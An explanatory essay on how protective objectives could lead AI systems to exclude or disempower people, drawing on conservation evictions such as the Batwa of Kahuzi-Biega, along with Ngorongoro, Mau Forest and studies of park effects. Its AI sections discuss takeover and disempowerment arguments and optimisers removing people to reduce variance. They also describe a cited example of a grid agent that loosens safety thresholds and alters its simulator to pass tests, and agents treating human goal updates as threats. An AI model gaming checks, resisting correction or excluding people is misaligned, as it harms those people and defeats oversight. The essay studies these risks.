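# Protective objectives that lead AI systems to exclude or disempower people

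## What protective objectives are and how they can exclude people

A protective objective is a goal of keeping some thing, place or group from harm or loss. Park services, lifeguards, museum conservators and software that monitors company networks for intruders all have such goals. Most of these goals are benign and some are admirable, but they can go wrong in the same way, because keeping people away from the protected thing, or too weak to affect it, can serve the goal as well as any other method.

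Nature conservation has the longest record of this failure. Many governments have created protected areas, meaning land or sea that law or custom reserves for conservation, by removing the residents and policing a boundary. Critics call this approach fortress conservation. It is based on the belief that wildlife does best when isolated from human disturbance. The main alternative is community-based conservation, in which residents keep limited rights to use the area, such as for grazing or fishing, and hold some or all of the authority over it.

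The same choice comes up in *AI 2040*, a scenario about the effects of advanced AI in which historic and nature preserves cover 99% of the world by 2036. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a July 2026 post, asks whether these preserves would exclude people or be shared with them, and what would happen to residents who want to stay. The scenario does not answer either question.

### Protection compared with production

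A company that wants profit needs workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reliance on human labour and thought is a large part of why economies and states serve human interests at all. A protective goal doesn't inherently require workers or customers. It is met when nothing is lost, so anyone who might cause loss counts as a risk, and a careful herder differs from a poacher only in how likely they are to cause damage.

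A protective objective is also never completed. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes transient goals, which end when the agent reaches a target such as charging a battery to 80%, from invariant goals, which the agent must enforce all the time. Avoiding collisions and guarding a forest are both invariant goals. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) further distinguishes reactive from proactive maintenance goals. An agent with a reactive goal repairs a breach after it happens, as when a Mars robot refuels once its tank drops below a threshold, while an agent with a proactive goal avoids situations that would lead to a breach. Proactive goals are more worrying for bystanders because they give an agent reason to act against somebody who has done nothing yet.

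Productive objectives can also be dangerous, because an agent that maximises output without limit has reasons to take control of things. But such an agent can regard people as helpers and customers as well as obstacles, while an agent with a protective objective may regard them only as obstacles.

### Objective functions and optimisers

An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes, and an optimiser is a procedure that searches for the outcome with the best score. The textbook section *4.8 Optimization* lists the parts of an optimisation problem: variables, each with a range of values; a function that assigns a number to every complete choice of values; and a criterion, usually to maximise or minimise that number.

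Suppose a planner can open or close each of ten footpaths in a reserve, and scores each plan by how much forest is likely to be standing in ten years. If every open path reduces the forest even slightly, the highest-scoring plan closes all ten. Villagers used the paths to reach a well, but the score doesn't count the harm to them, so the planner can exclude them without any dislike of them.

Picking the formula is therefore a value judgement, as *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) argues, and turning a goal into something measurable can leave values out. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for catching errors in optimisation models written by language models, treats a term missing from the objective as a standard type of mistake, which leaves behaviour that should have been penalised effectively unpenalised. One of its examples is workforce planning, where hiring, firing and wages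 all cost money. If the objective omits the firing cost, the plan can include dismissals at no cost.

### Threat, ward and fellow guardian

People can stand in three positions towards a protected thing.

Protective objectives can exclude people by treating them as a suspected threat. In Mongolia's Tengis Shishged reserve, a hunting ban has led to the arrest of some Dukha people, whose community had hunted there for centuries. AI software can support this kind of enforcement by combining satellite and camera data to detect poachers and plan ranger patrols. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for "planet-centered" AI, warns that in many places such tools become part of militarised conservation, with lasting effects on its legitimacy.

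People can themselves be what an objective protects. India bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island to shield its isolated inhabitants from disease, among other dangers. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants, with the humans standing in for superintelligent AI and the ants for us. In one version, the humans fill Mars with laboratories and use other planets to defend the ants, and the work never ends. The ants stay on Earth because the Ant Hill is sacred, and moving or altering it would violate the concept. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even in slightly modified hills. The ants come to no harm in the story, but they lose that option.

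The people an AI system excludes can also be protectors themselves. Scientific American's *AI Can Help Indigenous People Protect Biodiversity* describes Indigenous monitoring networks that protect wild species, and considers how neural networks that analyse sound from threatened ecosystems might help with conservation and land rights. Who gets access to the code and equipment remains a problem.

One person can be a threat to wildlife, be at risk, and help protect wildlife. A herder's cattle compete with antelope for grass, drought threatens the herder, and the herder is often the first to notice a snare. If a system's data has a field for threats but none for the other two roles, the system will record the herder only as a threat.

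### Exclusion, disempowerment and paternalism

Exclusion means keeping people out of a place, system or decision that they previously used or shared. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to bring about what they might want. Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. These overlap a lot in practice, but one can occur without another, and a distinction from the philosophy of power helps show when.

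Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates "power over" from "power to". Roughly, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things B would not otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Having power over people need not disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, but does so with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over others, "incapacitation" for the loss of the capacity to build a good everyday life, and "disenfranchisement" for the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation.

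Domination always has a loser, but one party can gain "power to", the ability to achieve its goals, without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth while the patients gain health. An AI system could likewise become very capable without anyone else becoming less so, and Bales therefore treats the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it as needing its own argument.

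Excluding people is an exercise of power over them, but whether it also disempowers them depends on what they can no longer do. Closing a path during the nesting season excludes walkers but barely affects their lives, while closing it permanently disempowers a family whose only water lies beyond it. People can also be disempowered without being forcibly excluded from anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI gradually takes over work and decisions, without any system seizing control. In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks, and in the more severe version they struggle to meet basic needs.

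Whether paternalism counts as domination depends on the test used. Bales discusses a view, drawn from the philosopher Amy Allen, on which power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit. A sincere guardian passes this test, as do the humans in Conitzer's example, even though their ants cannot leave Earth. Many benevolent guardians would fail a stricter test that Bales also mentions, on which power is domination if its holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them.

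### The argument in premises

The case that a protective objective tends to exclude people runs as follows.

1. The objective scores only the state of the protected thing.
2. People's actions add loss, or uncertainty about loss, to that state.
3. The agent can limit those actions.
4. Nothing in the score counts the limiting as bad.
5. So plans that limit people score higher than plans that leave them alone, and an optimiser will favour them.

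The general worry behind premise 1 is older than any discussion of protection. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, people value several attributes, the robot's score includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase its score, so the state would not be final.

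Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. But a second theorem shows that the loss can grow without limit if the neglected attribute can fall far enough and no feasible gain elsewhere would make up for it. The proof assumes that attributes compete for resources, so it does not apply to a park where residents can come and go without any loss to the forest.

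Premise 2 is wider than it looks, because people need not do any damage on balance. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an agent told only to hold a quantity v at 15, with the score −(v − 15)². The expected score is then

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average of v and Var(v) its variance, a measure of how widely it swings. Getting the average right deals with the second term. The first improves only when the agent makes the world more predictable, which could mean building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or "removing any humans that might get in the way". The square is not essential. Any score that peaks at the target penalises spread around it.

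For example, a forest might have a target area of 100,000 hectares and be scored by the negative square of its deviation from that target. Storms and fires move the area around the target with a standard deviation of 3,000 hectares. Villagers who clear and replant add independent changes that average zero, with a standard deviation of 4,000 hectares. In units of thousands of hectares, the variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the expected score is −25. Removing the villagers raises it to −9, even though they did no net harm to the forest.

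The post *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's claim, arguing that a system is likely to push neglected variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. That seems a fair reason to expect systems to hesitate before taking drastic, untested steps. It is less reassuring when a system's objective is to protect something, because the system can't fully predict what people will do, and keeping them out can look like the cautious choice.

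Premise 4 can fail even when premise 1 holds. Excluding people may damage the protected thing, for instance if evicted residents stop reporting fires or start helping poachers, and the exclusion then indirectly lowers the score. Bales makes a similar point about AI systems in general. Such a system might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them being a threat, and the second motive is enough for a protective agent. But force invites retaliation, so trade may be the better way to reduce the threat. Bales also thinks the argument needs a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, because a weak system cannot control people and a very strong one may have little to fear from them. The risk is greater when a goal has a large scale and a long horizon, since even minor interference then lowers the score a little, and a duty to protect something forever has a long horizon by default.

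### Which premise each remedy attacks

Remedies aimed at premise 1 broaden what the score measures. A designer can add residents' welfare to it, or reward the agent for preserving people's ability to act, for which researchers have proposed a formal measure called empowerment. It is hard to know when the score includes everything it should. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable agents with fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. They prove a lower bound on the information a designer must supply to make such an objective safe. The bound grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe fallbacks needed in case the first is out of reach. The proof makes the harsh assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. A second theorem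 allows generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but they still doubt that this solves the designer's problem.

A person can instead keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can benefit the human in their model, even under pessimistic assumptions about how the robot behaves between updates. But the human has to retain the power to make those updates, and an agent guarding its current goal might see that power as a threat.

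Community-based conservation challenges premise 2. If residents prevent more loss than they cause, removing them lowers the score, and a competent optimiser with accurate data would leave them in place. The choice of baseline (the state of the world against which the system measures harm or change) also affects this premise, but by changing the definition of loss rather than the facts. If the baseline includes ordinary grazing, the system doesn't count that grazing as a loss.

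Limiting what the agent can do addresses premise 3. A hard constraint, which the system may not break whatever the benefit, rules out some plans entirely. Rights of consent and a power to stop the project give other people part of the decision. Weaker optimisation also helps. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator to keep passing. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a change accepted. Under their assumptions, constraining capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still achieves more than doing nothing, but the designer has to find that amount.

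Two kinds of penalty target Premise 4. One is a term in the objective that penalizes harm to people, and the other penalizes the agent's overall impact on the world. A penalty for harm is easy to specify, but a large enough benefit to the forest will outweigh it, and the agent will still carry out the eviction.

### Why conservation counts as evidence

Conservation is a useful example because its mandate was often sincere and because researchers measured the effects on wildlife and on the people who had to move. Published estimates of how many people were displaced differ by orders of magnitude. Few other protective goals have been pursued for so long and in so many countries, with both fortress and community versions to compare.

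*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it wishful thinking to suppose that AIs will preserve humans because humans preserve nature. Its main reason is that AIs would probably end up with strange desires unlike ours. This is a good objection to taking comfort from conservation, but parks can still be evidence of what happens to people when someone does hold a protective goal.

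Mixed motives are a bigger problem. Safari tourism has paid for some evictions, and the land that Botswana's San people had to leave lies in a rich diamond field. An eviction is weak evidence of what protection does by itself when the government stood to gain in these ways, so cases without such gains deserve more weight.

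## How conservation mandates led to evictions, and what became of the people moved

Conservation evictions tend to follow the same few steps, with different people responsible for each. The people who propose a park seldom have to remove its residents themselves, and that work falls to guards who usually had no say in where the boundary went. The result is known as fortress conservation. *Decolonising Conservation Policy* (Domínguez and Luoma, 2020) reports that rangers under this model often use violence, and that tourism, safari hunting and research are the only approved uses of the land. Domínguez and Luoma write as lawyers for evicted communities, so they argue for one side, but the managers of the park discussed below accept the main facts.

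### From wilderness to eviction

The process starts when officials record the land as wilderness or as unoccupied, without recording who uses the forest and under which customary rules. Colonial law in much of Africa and Asia tied ownership to cultivation, so people who hunted, gathered or grazed animals had no title that a court would recognise. According to Domínguez and Luoma, independent governments often kept these land laws. Brockington, Igoe and Schmidt-Soltau observe in *Conservation, Human Rights, and Poverty Reduction* that in many countries the official idea of a national park still has no place for rural livelihoods, which makes people in parks a "category error".

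A biologist or a conservation agency might then propose a boundary, which a head of state or a parliament approves. The boundary follows the animals and their habitat. A proposal can be entirely right about the animals without mentioning the villages inside the boundary.

The new legal status turns ordinary uses into offences. Gathering firewood inside the boundary becomes illegal, however little is taken. The words used for the people there change too. In June 2026 a regional commissioner in Tanzania ordered people out of the Mkuti Forest Reserve by 30 July, though the government had at least allocated them land in another village and prepared a school for their children. allAfrica's *Tanzania Orders Mkuti Forest Invaders to Leave Before August, 2026* (2026) calls them "invaders" throughout. The word may be accurate in this case, but it presupposes that they don't belong in the forest.

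Guards then enforce the rule, deciding case by case whom to stop. A guard can see that a woman is inside the boundary, but not whether her family has lived there for centuries or whether what she gathers does any damage.

Finally the residents leave. Soldiers may remove them in a day, or the ban on hunting and grazing may leave them too little to live on, and they go without being forced. Brockington and Igoe (2006), in *Eviction for Conservation*, call eviction the most violent thing a state can do to law-abiding citizens. They add that it isn't the most prevalent problem facing people in and around protected areas, and warn that focusing on it can distract from the others.

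Often nobody has a practical reason to count the residents or ask how they will eat until this last step, when the boundary is already law. This can happen without anyone wishing the residents harm. It is the same problem of a missing term in the objective described earlier, but spread across several offices.

### The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega

Kahuzi-Biega National Park covers nearly 6,000 square kilometres of mountain and lowland forest in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. It is best known for Grauer's gorilla, also called the eastern lowland gorilla, of which about 6,800 remain. According to *The Park*, a history by the Wildlife Conservation Society, 23% of them live there. The Society, an American organisation, now co-manages the park. The forest was also home to the Batwa, hunter-gatherers whom neighbouring groups recognise as its original inhabitants.

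In 1937 the governor general of the Belgian Congo declared the Kahuzi mountains a reserve, but the Batwa stayed and went on living as before. There was no general eviction for the next 33 years, and in 1952 the colonial administration even set up three blocks for livestock farming in the south of the reserve.

That changed when Adrien Deschryver, a Belgian conservationist, proposed a national park. The University of Arizona's *Kahuzi Biega National Park* recounts that Deschryver first relied on Batwa guides to find the gorillas, and later returned with armed guards to drive the Batwa out. President Mobutu's government created the park in November 1970 and banned all human presence in it. At first officials moved some Batwa families elsewhere in the forest. In July 1975 the government expanded the park from 60,000 to 600,000 hectares to connect the highland gorillas with those in the lowlands.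 The Wildlife Conservation Society acknowledges that this displaced many more people without their free, prior and informed consent. The World Rainforest Movement's *The Batwa and their Return to Ancestral Lands* lists six hills that the authorities cleared between 1970 and 1985.

Connecting two gorilla populations is a sensible conservation aim, but it doesn't require anyone to find out how several thousand hunter-gatherers will live without the forest. The government gave them no land or compensation.

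The World Rainforest Movement describes legal exceptions to the conservation rules, including for the food security of people living beside protected areas, but no measures exist to put these exceptions into practice. Batwa who return for herbs, firewood or game have risked fines, prison and, according to Domínguez and Luoma, being shot.

The ban was also applied unevenly. Witnesses later testified that Tembo, Shi, Havu and Hutu communities kept farms and whole villages inside the park and made money there from minerals, cattle and timber.

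### The courts, the return and the ruling

The Batwa sued, but in 2011 a district court in South Kivu dismissed the case. The court reasoned that it would have to decide whether the laws creating the park were constitutional, which it had no power to do. An appeal court agreed. The Batwa took the case to the Supreme Court in December 2013, and two years later that court had still not set a hearing date.

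Negotiations that the Batwa and the park authorities began in 2014 were no more successful. The talks followed the Whakatane Mechanism, a procedure that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) developed for historical grievances of this kind. The authorities said the Batwa could not return because the park was strictly protected. They suggested land elsewhere but had provided none by 2020.

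In October 2018 groups of Batwa started going back anyway. Mongabay's *Park guardians or destroyers* (2025) reports that about 2,000 men, women and children returned over the following months, rebuilt houses and churches and prepared their old fields. The authorities sent soldiers to remove them. A 2019 agreement in Bukavu promised land and services, but BusinessLIVE's *Congo's Batwa in desperate fight for ancestral land* (2023) reports that an estimated 10,000 Batwa were still waiting in settlements at the park's edge.

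Meanwhile, two rights organisations had taken the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Union's human rights charter. Congo ratified the charter in 1987, but its government never filed a defence, despite years of reminders. The Commission decided the case in 2022 but did not publish the decision until June 2024. Lawyers told Inside Climate News that mistakes in the French text caused the delay (*International Human Rights Commission Condemns 'Fortress Conservation'*).

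In its ruling on *Communication 588/15*, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Congo had violated the Batwa's rights to life, property, religion, health and culture, among others. The ruling's most general point is that the burden of proof lies with the state, which should not create a park at the expense of the original occupants "unless the State can prove that the actions of these populations are harmful". At Kahuzi-Biega, by contrast, the ban had applied to everyone for half a century, and nobody had to show that a particular use did damage.

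The Commission made 19 requests, including titled land, reintegration into the forest, compensation, royalties and a public apology. One request asks the government to remove non-Batwa people from Batwa land within six months, so the remedy for the Batwa's eviction includes evicting other groups. Fergus O'Leary Simpson, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, pointed out in Mongabay's *Historic DRC decision on Batwa park evictions faces implementation hurdles* (2024) that some of those groups also consider themselves indigenous to the forest.

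Simpson also disputes the Commission's declaration that Batwa occupation posed no danger to biodiversity. He thinks most Batwa probably did little damage to the forest in the past, but satellite images show thousands of hectares of clearing in the highlands since the 2018 return. His team's fieldwork links much of this to a charcoal trade that supplies nearby cities, in which some Batwa leaders take part alongside officials and armed groups. Simpson and the Commission could both be right, since they are describing different decades. The Commission was judging an eviction in the 1970s and had no opposing evidence before it, and people who have spent 40 years in poverty beside a charcoal market may use a forest differently from their grandparents. One Batwa man told Mongabay that they cut trees and hunt because they can't otherwise feed their families. If so, the eviction helped create the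 threat that officials now cite for keeping the Batwa out.

The ruling isn't binding. By November 2024 the government had offered no timetable, and KfW, the German state bank that helps fund the park, said it finances activities on the basis of applicable law and that the Commission had addressed its findings to Congo. allAfrica's *Parc National de Kahuzi-Biega* (2026) reported in June that clashes between Batwa and guards continued, and that rebels were using the park as a rear base for poaching and mining. *The first people of the forest still hunted* (Clayton, 2026) describes an attack in March 2026 on a Batwa village outside the park, in which gunmen believed to be from a rebel movement killed two women and three children. Rights groups see it as part of a pattern of violence aimed at taking Batwa land. Conservation didn't cause that attack, but people without secure land have few defences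 against other groups that want it.

### Two disputes in 2026

The Tanzanian government wants Maasai herders to leave the Ngorongoro Conservation Area. Two presidential commissions endorsed relocation in 2026, according to CIVICUS's *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026). The government presents the moves as voluntary and necessary to stop environmental damage. Yannick Ndoinyo, the area's member of parliament, supports conservation but disputes that the moves are voluntary. He told Mwananchi, in *Ndoinyo ataja kitakachomaliza changamoto Ngorongoro*, that many residents do not want to leave their ancestral land, and that listening to them would do more to solve Ngorongoro's problems than relocation alone.

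A United Nations committee on racial discrimination has told Tanzania to stop forced evictions of Maasai. The Standard's *Tanzania must stop forced evictions of Maasai* reports that the committee found opponents of relocation had repeatedly faced arbitrary arrest, intimidation and reprisals. If that is right, a list of families who agreed to go is poor evidence of consent, because while some will have wanted the new house and land, others will have agreed after seeing what happened to people who refused.

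Kenya is trying to settle its dispute with people evicted from the Mau Forest by paying them. The government had removed them to protect a "water tower", an upland forest that feeds rivers. In August 2026 President William Ruto declared the matter closed after 13,000 evictees received 200,000 shillings each, 2.6 billion in total (allAfrica, *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each*, 2026). This is more than the Batwa ever got, but the payment came after the eviction, so nobody could decline the deal. Woodhouse, Bedelian and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on poorer countries and interviewed 25 experts for *Rethinking entrenched narratives about protected areas and human wellbeing* (2022), and concluded that compensation for the costs of conservation is rarely sufficient.

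### How many people conservation has displaced

Nobody knows how many people conservation has evicted. Estimates vary widely even for the Kahuzi-Biega evictions, which are among the most closely studied in the world. bioGraphic's *Gorillas in Their Midst* gives "several hundred" people evicted during the park's creation, which may leave out the 1975 expansion. Domínguez and Luoma give 3,000 to 6,000 individuals. The African Commission's summary of the complaint gives about 6,000 *families*, which would be 30,000 people at five per family. Initiative for Equality's *What Happens in the Park* (2022) estimates 6,000 Batwa among "many thousands" expelled, so counts of Batwa alone leave out other people who lost their homes.

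In the most careful global review, Brockington and Igoe searched the published literature for every report of an eviction from a protected area. They found cases at only 184 protected areas and gave no global total. Many reports omitted the date, the number of people evicted or the reason. Cases clustered in Africa, South and South-East Asia and North America, and most of the protected areas concerned dated from before 1980. Studies of eviction were few before 1990 and became much more common afterwards, mainly because historians had begun looking into old cases. A region may therefore have few reported evictions because few happened there or because few historians have studied it.

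For comparison, Brockington and colleagues counted about 49,000 strictly protected areas worldwide around that time. The gap in knowledge was partly deliberate. They report that the head of the IUCN told a 2004 meeting that a proposed global assessment of conservation's social impacts was unlikely to win support in its programmes, because powerful groups inside feared the results "might be used against conservation itself".

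The Wire Science's *Study Finds 13,450 Families Living Near Protected Areas Displaced Since 2000* reports a more recent count from India, based on a map of conflicts that researchers at the Environmental Justice Atlas and the Indian non-profit Kalpavriksh compiled. The map covers 26 of the 870 protected areas that India had in 2020. Two tiger reserves account for a quarter of the total. The authorities moved 2,952 families from 16 villages in Melghat in 2007 and 450 families from Kanha in 2014. If the map's cases are accurate, the national total is at least as high as its count and could be much higher.

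The often-quoted figure of 250,000 people evicted worldwide since 1990 also adds up reported cases, and has the same weakness. The other widely quoted estimate, 10.8 million to 173 million, was calculated rather than counted, by multiplying the area of protected land by an assumed population density before protection. The top of the range is sixteen times the bottom because the highest assumed density is sixteen times the lowest.

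The low figures leave out every eviction that nobody recorded, while the high ones rest on the assumption that people left a protected area as soon as it was legally established, which often didn't happen. Brockington and colleagues cite surveys in which people lived in or used between 50% and 100% of the stricter protected areas in South America and Asia. Much of that use was illegal, so stricter enforcement could still displace millions of people who don't yet appear in any count of evictions. Studies also define displacement differently. Some count a family that keeps its house at the park's edge but loses its pasture, and others don't.

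I don't think these numbers support a single estimate, but hundreds of thousands looks too low, and there is very little evidence for anything above a hundred million.

### What happened to the people moved

*Poverty Risks and National Parks* (2006), by Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau, is the main attempt to establish what happened to displaced people across several parks. It examined twelve parks in six Central African countries. From studying people displaced by dams and other large projects, Cernea had identified eight ways in which displacement makes people poor: they lose land, work, homes, social standing, secure food, health, access to shared resources and the community itself. Cernea and Schmidt-Soltau found the same risks around the parks, and few working resettlement programmes. They argued that forced displacement should stop being a mainstream conservation strategy. They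 also counted people as displaced if they kept their houses but were banned from using the forest, since a ban can take away the same livelihood.

The Batwa suffered nearly everything on that list. They became squatters on other people's land, and many worked their neighbours' fields without pay. Witnesses told the African Commission that hospitals demanded deposits the Batwa couldn't afford, while the medicinal plants they used to rely on were inside the park. Elders could no longer take children into the forest to teach them about it. IIED's *Today, our forest is called a park* reports that Batwa women had equal status in their society before the expulsion and lost it afterwards, a loss that a survey of incomes would miss.

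Domínguez and Luoma report that half of the Batwa expelled from the park had died by the early 1980s. This figure is hard to interpret because it comes without a death rate for similar people who stayed in the forest, and any percentage is uncertain because the number of people the government expelled is disputed. The evidence of severe hardship doesn't depend on this figure.

### Why studies also find less poverty near parks

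Other researchers have found that parks reduce poverty. *Protected Areas Reduced Poverty in Costa Rica and Thailand* (2010), by Kwaw Andam, Paul Ferraro and colleagues, matched communities near parks with unprotected communities that had started out similar, and found that those near parks ended up less poor. Communities near parks were poorer than the national average, but governments tend to put parks on remote, steep land where people were already poor.

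Robin Naidoo and colleagues (2019) used surveys of more than 60,000 households in 34 developing countries to compare households near protected areas with similar households far away. Those near protected areas with tourism were 17% wealthier and 16% less likely to be poor.

These results are compatible with what happened to the Batwa. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 households live around a new park, each with an income of 100. The government evicts 50 of them, who move far away and see their incomes fall to 40. Tourism raises the incomes of the other 950 to 105. A survey of people living near the park would find a 5% gain because it would miss the evicted households. Even a survey that traced all of them would find an average income of 101.75, still a small gain, although 50 households had lost more than half their income.

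Woodhouse and colleagues argue that protected areas can reduce material poverty, but that excluding people from them does substantial local harm, often to the poorest. They add that averages of material goods hide both who is harmed and the losses that have no price. For example, a census can record a metal roof but will not usually record access to a burial ground.

The places differ too. Naidoo found gains in wealth near parks with tourism, which Costa Rica and Thailand have a great deal of, but a park in a war zone has less tourism income to share. The matched studies are good evidence that protection need not impoverish the people around it, and they cast doubt on the claim that parks are generally bad for local people. But they weren't designed to follow people who were evicted, so they can't show that eviction did those people any good.

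### Was protection only a pretext?

Many of the people affected think that governments wanted the land, control or tourist income all along. In the Forest Peoples Programme's *Declaration by the Batwa indigenous people*, the Batwa say that the state expelled them "on the pretext of" creating the park. Local authorities claimed that Batwa who returned would threaten the ecosystem. The African Commission also called this claim a pretext, because the Batwa traditionally neither hunted gorillas nor felled the forest.

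That reasoning shows at most that the claim was false. Many officials sincerely believed false things about hunter-gatherers. Showing that the claim was a pretext would require evidence that the officials had another aim and would have acted the same way without the conservation argument.

Uneven enforcement is the strongest evidence that conservation was a pretext at Kahuzi-Biega. Farmers and miners stayed, which is hard to explain if the aim was an empty forest. One witness thought that they had an arrangement with the park authorities. The Commission found discrimination, and it is hard to disagree. However, a sincere but underfunded park service might also have started with the people who were easiest to move, and the Batwa had no land titles and no seats on local councils. Selective enforcement shows that prejudice or corruption helped decide who had to leave, but it doesn't rule out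 a sincere wish to protect gorillas.

German technical aid began in 1978, UNESCO listed the park in 1980 and KfW became involved in 2008, all after the main expulsions. This timing suggests that money was not the motive. The government might have hoped for such income, but the recorded reason for the 1975 expansion was to link gorilla populations, which it did.

Later use of the land is also evidence of a government's motives. A government that evicts hunters to protect a forest and then licenses a mine there probably had other priorities. The Commission found that Congo had exploited the forest's resources or let others do so. Some of that exploitation is weak evidence of motives in 1970, because armed groups overran much of the region in the 1990s and the state could not have kept them out.

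Protection seems to have been a real cause of the ban at Kahuzi-Biega, while discrimination shaped who was harmed by it. The motive at Ngorongoro is less clear. Witness Radio's *Tanzania's surge in conservation investments is under the UN spotlight* (2026) reports that Tanzania is trying to attract billions in investment for conservation and nature tourism, and removing herders could serve that aim as well as the stated one. It would help to know whether the government limits hotels and roads in the area as strictly as it limits cattle. Brockington and Igoe found similar mixtures of motives elsewhere. Where eviction was still common, it was often tied to arguments about environmental degradation, as in Tanzania, or about how people in parks ought to develop, as in Botswana.

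A law that bans all human presence lets a government remove people without showing that they did any harm, even if conservation is only a pretext. In Congo, the park laws also gave two courts a reason not to hear the Batwa's case.

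## Whether keeping people out protects nature

Whether an eviction protected the forest is a separate question from whether it was fair, and it is harder to answer than it looks. The argument that a protective objective leads to exclusion rests on the assumption that people add to the loss of whatever the objective protects. Where that assumption is wrong, keeping people out won't help and can make things worse.

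### Why raw comparisons mislead

People usually clear less forest inside parks than outside them, but this difference doesn't show how much protection helps, because much of the forest in parks would still be standing without it. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* cites work by Joppa and Pfaff, who found that most networks of protected areas lie high up, on steep slopes and far from roads and cities.

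The effect of a park is therefore the difference between the forest there now and the forest that would have been there without the park. *Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* gives two examples of conclusions that don't follow from the current state of the forest alone. People often call Costa Rica's parks a success because they are still almost fully forested. Parks in Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, had lost so much forest that some researchers doubted they were viable.

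A matched comparison estimates what would have happened without the park. Researchers divide the map into small plots and record features that affect whether a plot is worth clearing, such as slope, rainfall, soil and distance to a road. They pair each protected plot with unprotected plots that have similar features, and compare how much forest the two groups lost.

In a hypothetical example, a park and the unprotected land around it each cover 1,000 square kilometres, but most of the park is remote and most of the land outside is near roads.

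| | Park: area | Park: cleared | Outside: area | Outside: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote land | 900 km² | 9 km² (1%) | 200 km² | 4 km² (2%) |
| Land near roads | 100 km² | 10 km² (10%) | 800 km² | 160 km² (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 km² | 19 km² (1.9%) | 1,000 km² | 164 km² (16.4%) |

If the park had been cleared at the same rates as the land outside it, it would have lost 2% of its remote land (18 km²) and 20% of its land near roads (20 km²), or 38 km² in total. It actually lost 19 km², so protection halved the clearing and saved 19 km², far less than the 88% cut and 145 km² saving that the raw totals suggest. More than half of the 19 km² saved was in the tenth of the park near roads. Real parks can show the same pattern. *Effectiveness of Strict vs. Multiple Use Protected Areas in Reducing Tropical Forest Fires* summarises a study of Costa Rica, which found that parks had a greater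 effect where there was more pressure on the land, such as near the capital.

The correction can be large with real data too. Matching reduced the estimated effect of protection in 80% of the 147 countries that Joppa and Pfaff studied, although protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of them. In Chile, according to *Creating Protected Areas on Public Lands*, a raw comparison implied that people would have cleared 16.9% of the protected plots by 2011 if the government had left them unprotected. A comparison with only public land that had never become a park put the figure at 1.1%.

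But researchers can only match on what they have measured. If a government tends to put parks where villagers already guard the forest, and no dataset records the guarding, researchers using matched comparisons will attribute the effect of the villagers' work to the park.

### Ethiopia's protected areas

Few studies measure the effects of parks on both land and people. Jago, Gizaw and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas*, did this for 63 protected areas, leaving out those created after 2000. They looked at six outcomes: changes in forest, farmland and grassland, and in households' months of adequate food, variety of diet and possessions.

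For the land outcomes, they compared one-kilometre squares inside protected areas with unprotected squares matched on elevation, slope, climate, suitability for farming, access to cities, population and original land cover, among other things. They analysed strict areas (IUCN category II, which covers national parks) separately from less strict ones.

| Change between 2000 and about 2020, compared with matched land | Strict areas | Less strict areas |
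|---|---|---|
| Forest loss | 25% less (about 30 km²) | no detectable difference |
| Spread of farmland | 44% less (262 km²) | 73% less (795 km²) |
| Grassland | 1,850 km² more | 919 km² more |

The forest result is the least certain of these. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 59 km², so the true effect could be close to zero. Strict areas did better than less strict ones on forest but worse on farmland, and the two kinds of area are in different places, so these figures don't establish that strictness itself helped.

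For the household outcomes, Jago and colleagues used data from families surveyed in both 2011–12 and 2015–16. They compared 401 households inside or within roughly 10 km of protected areas with 401 similar households more than 20 km away. Households near protected areas lost about a month of adequate food on average, while the others saw almost no change. The estimated difference was 1.23 months. If the effect was similar for all 3.2 million households that lived near protected areas in 2011, together they had 3.9 million fewer household-months of adequate food.

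Households near protected areas also lost possessions while the others gained them, though this result is less certain. Jago and colleagues repeated the analysis with 56 other ways of matching households. All the valid ones showed an effect in the same direction for food, but only 70% did for possessions. They found no detectable difference in variety of diet.

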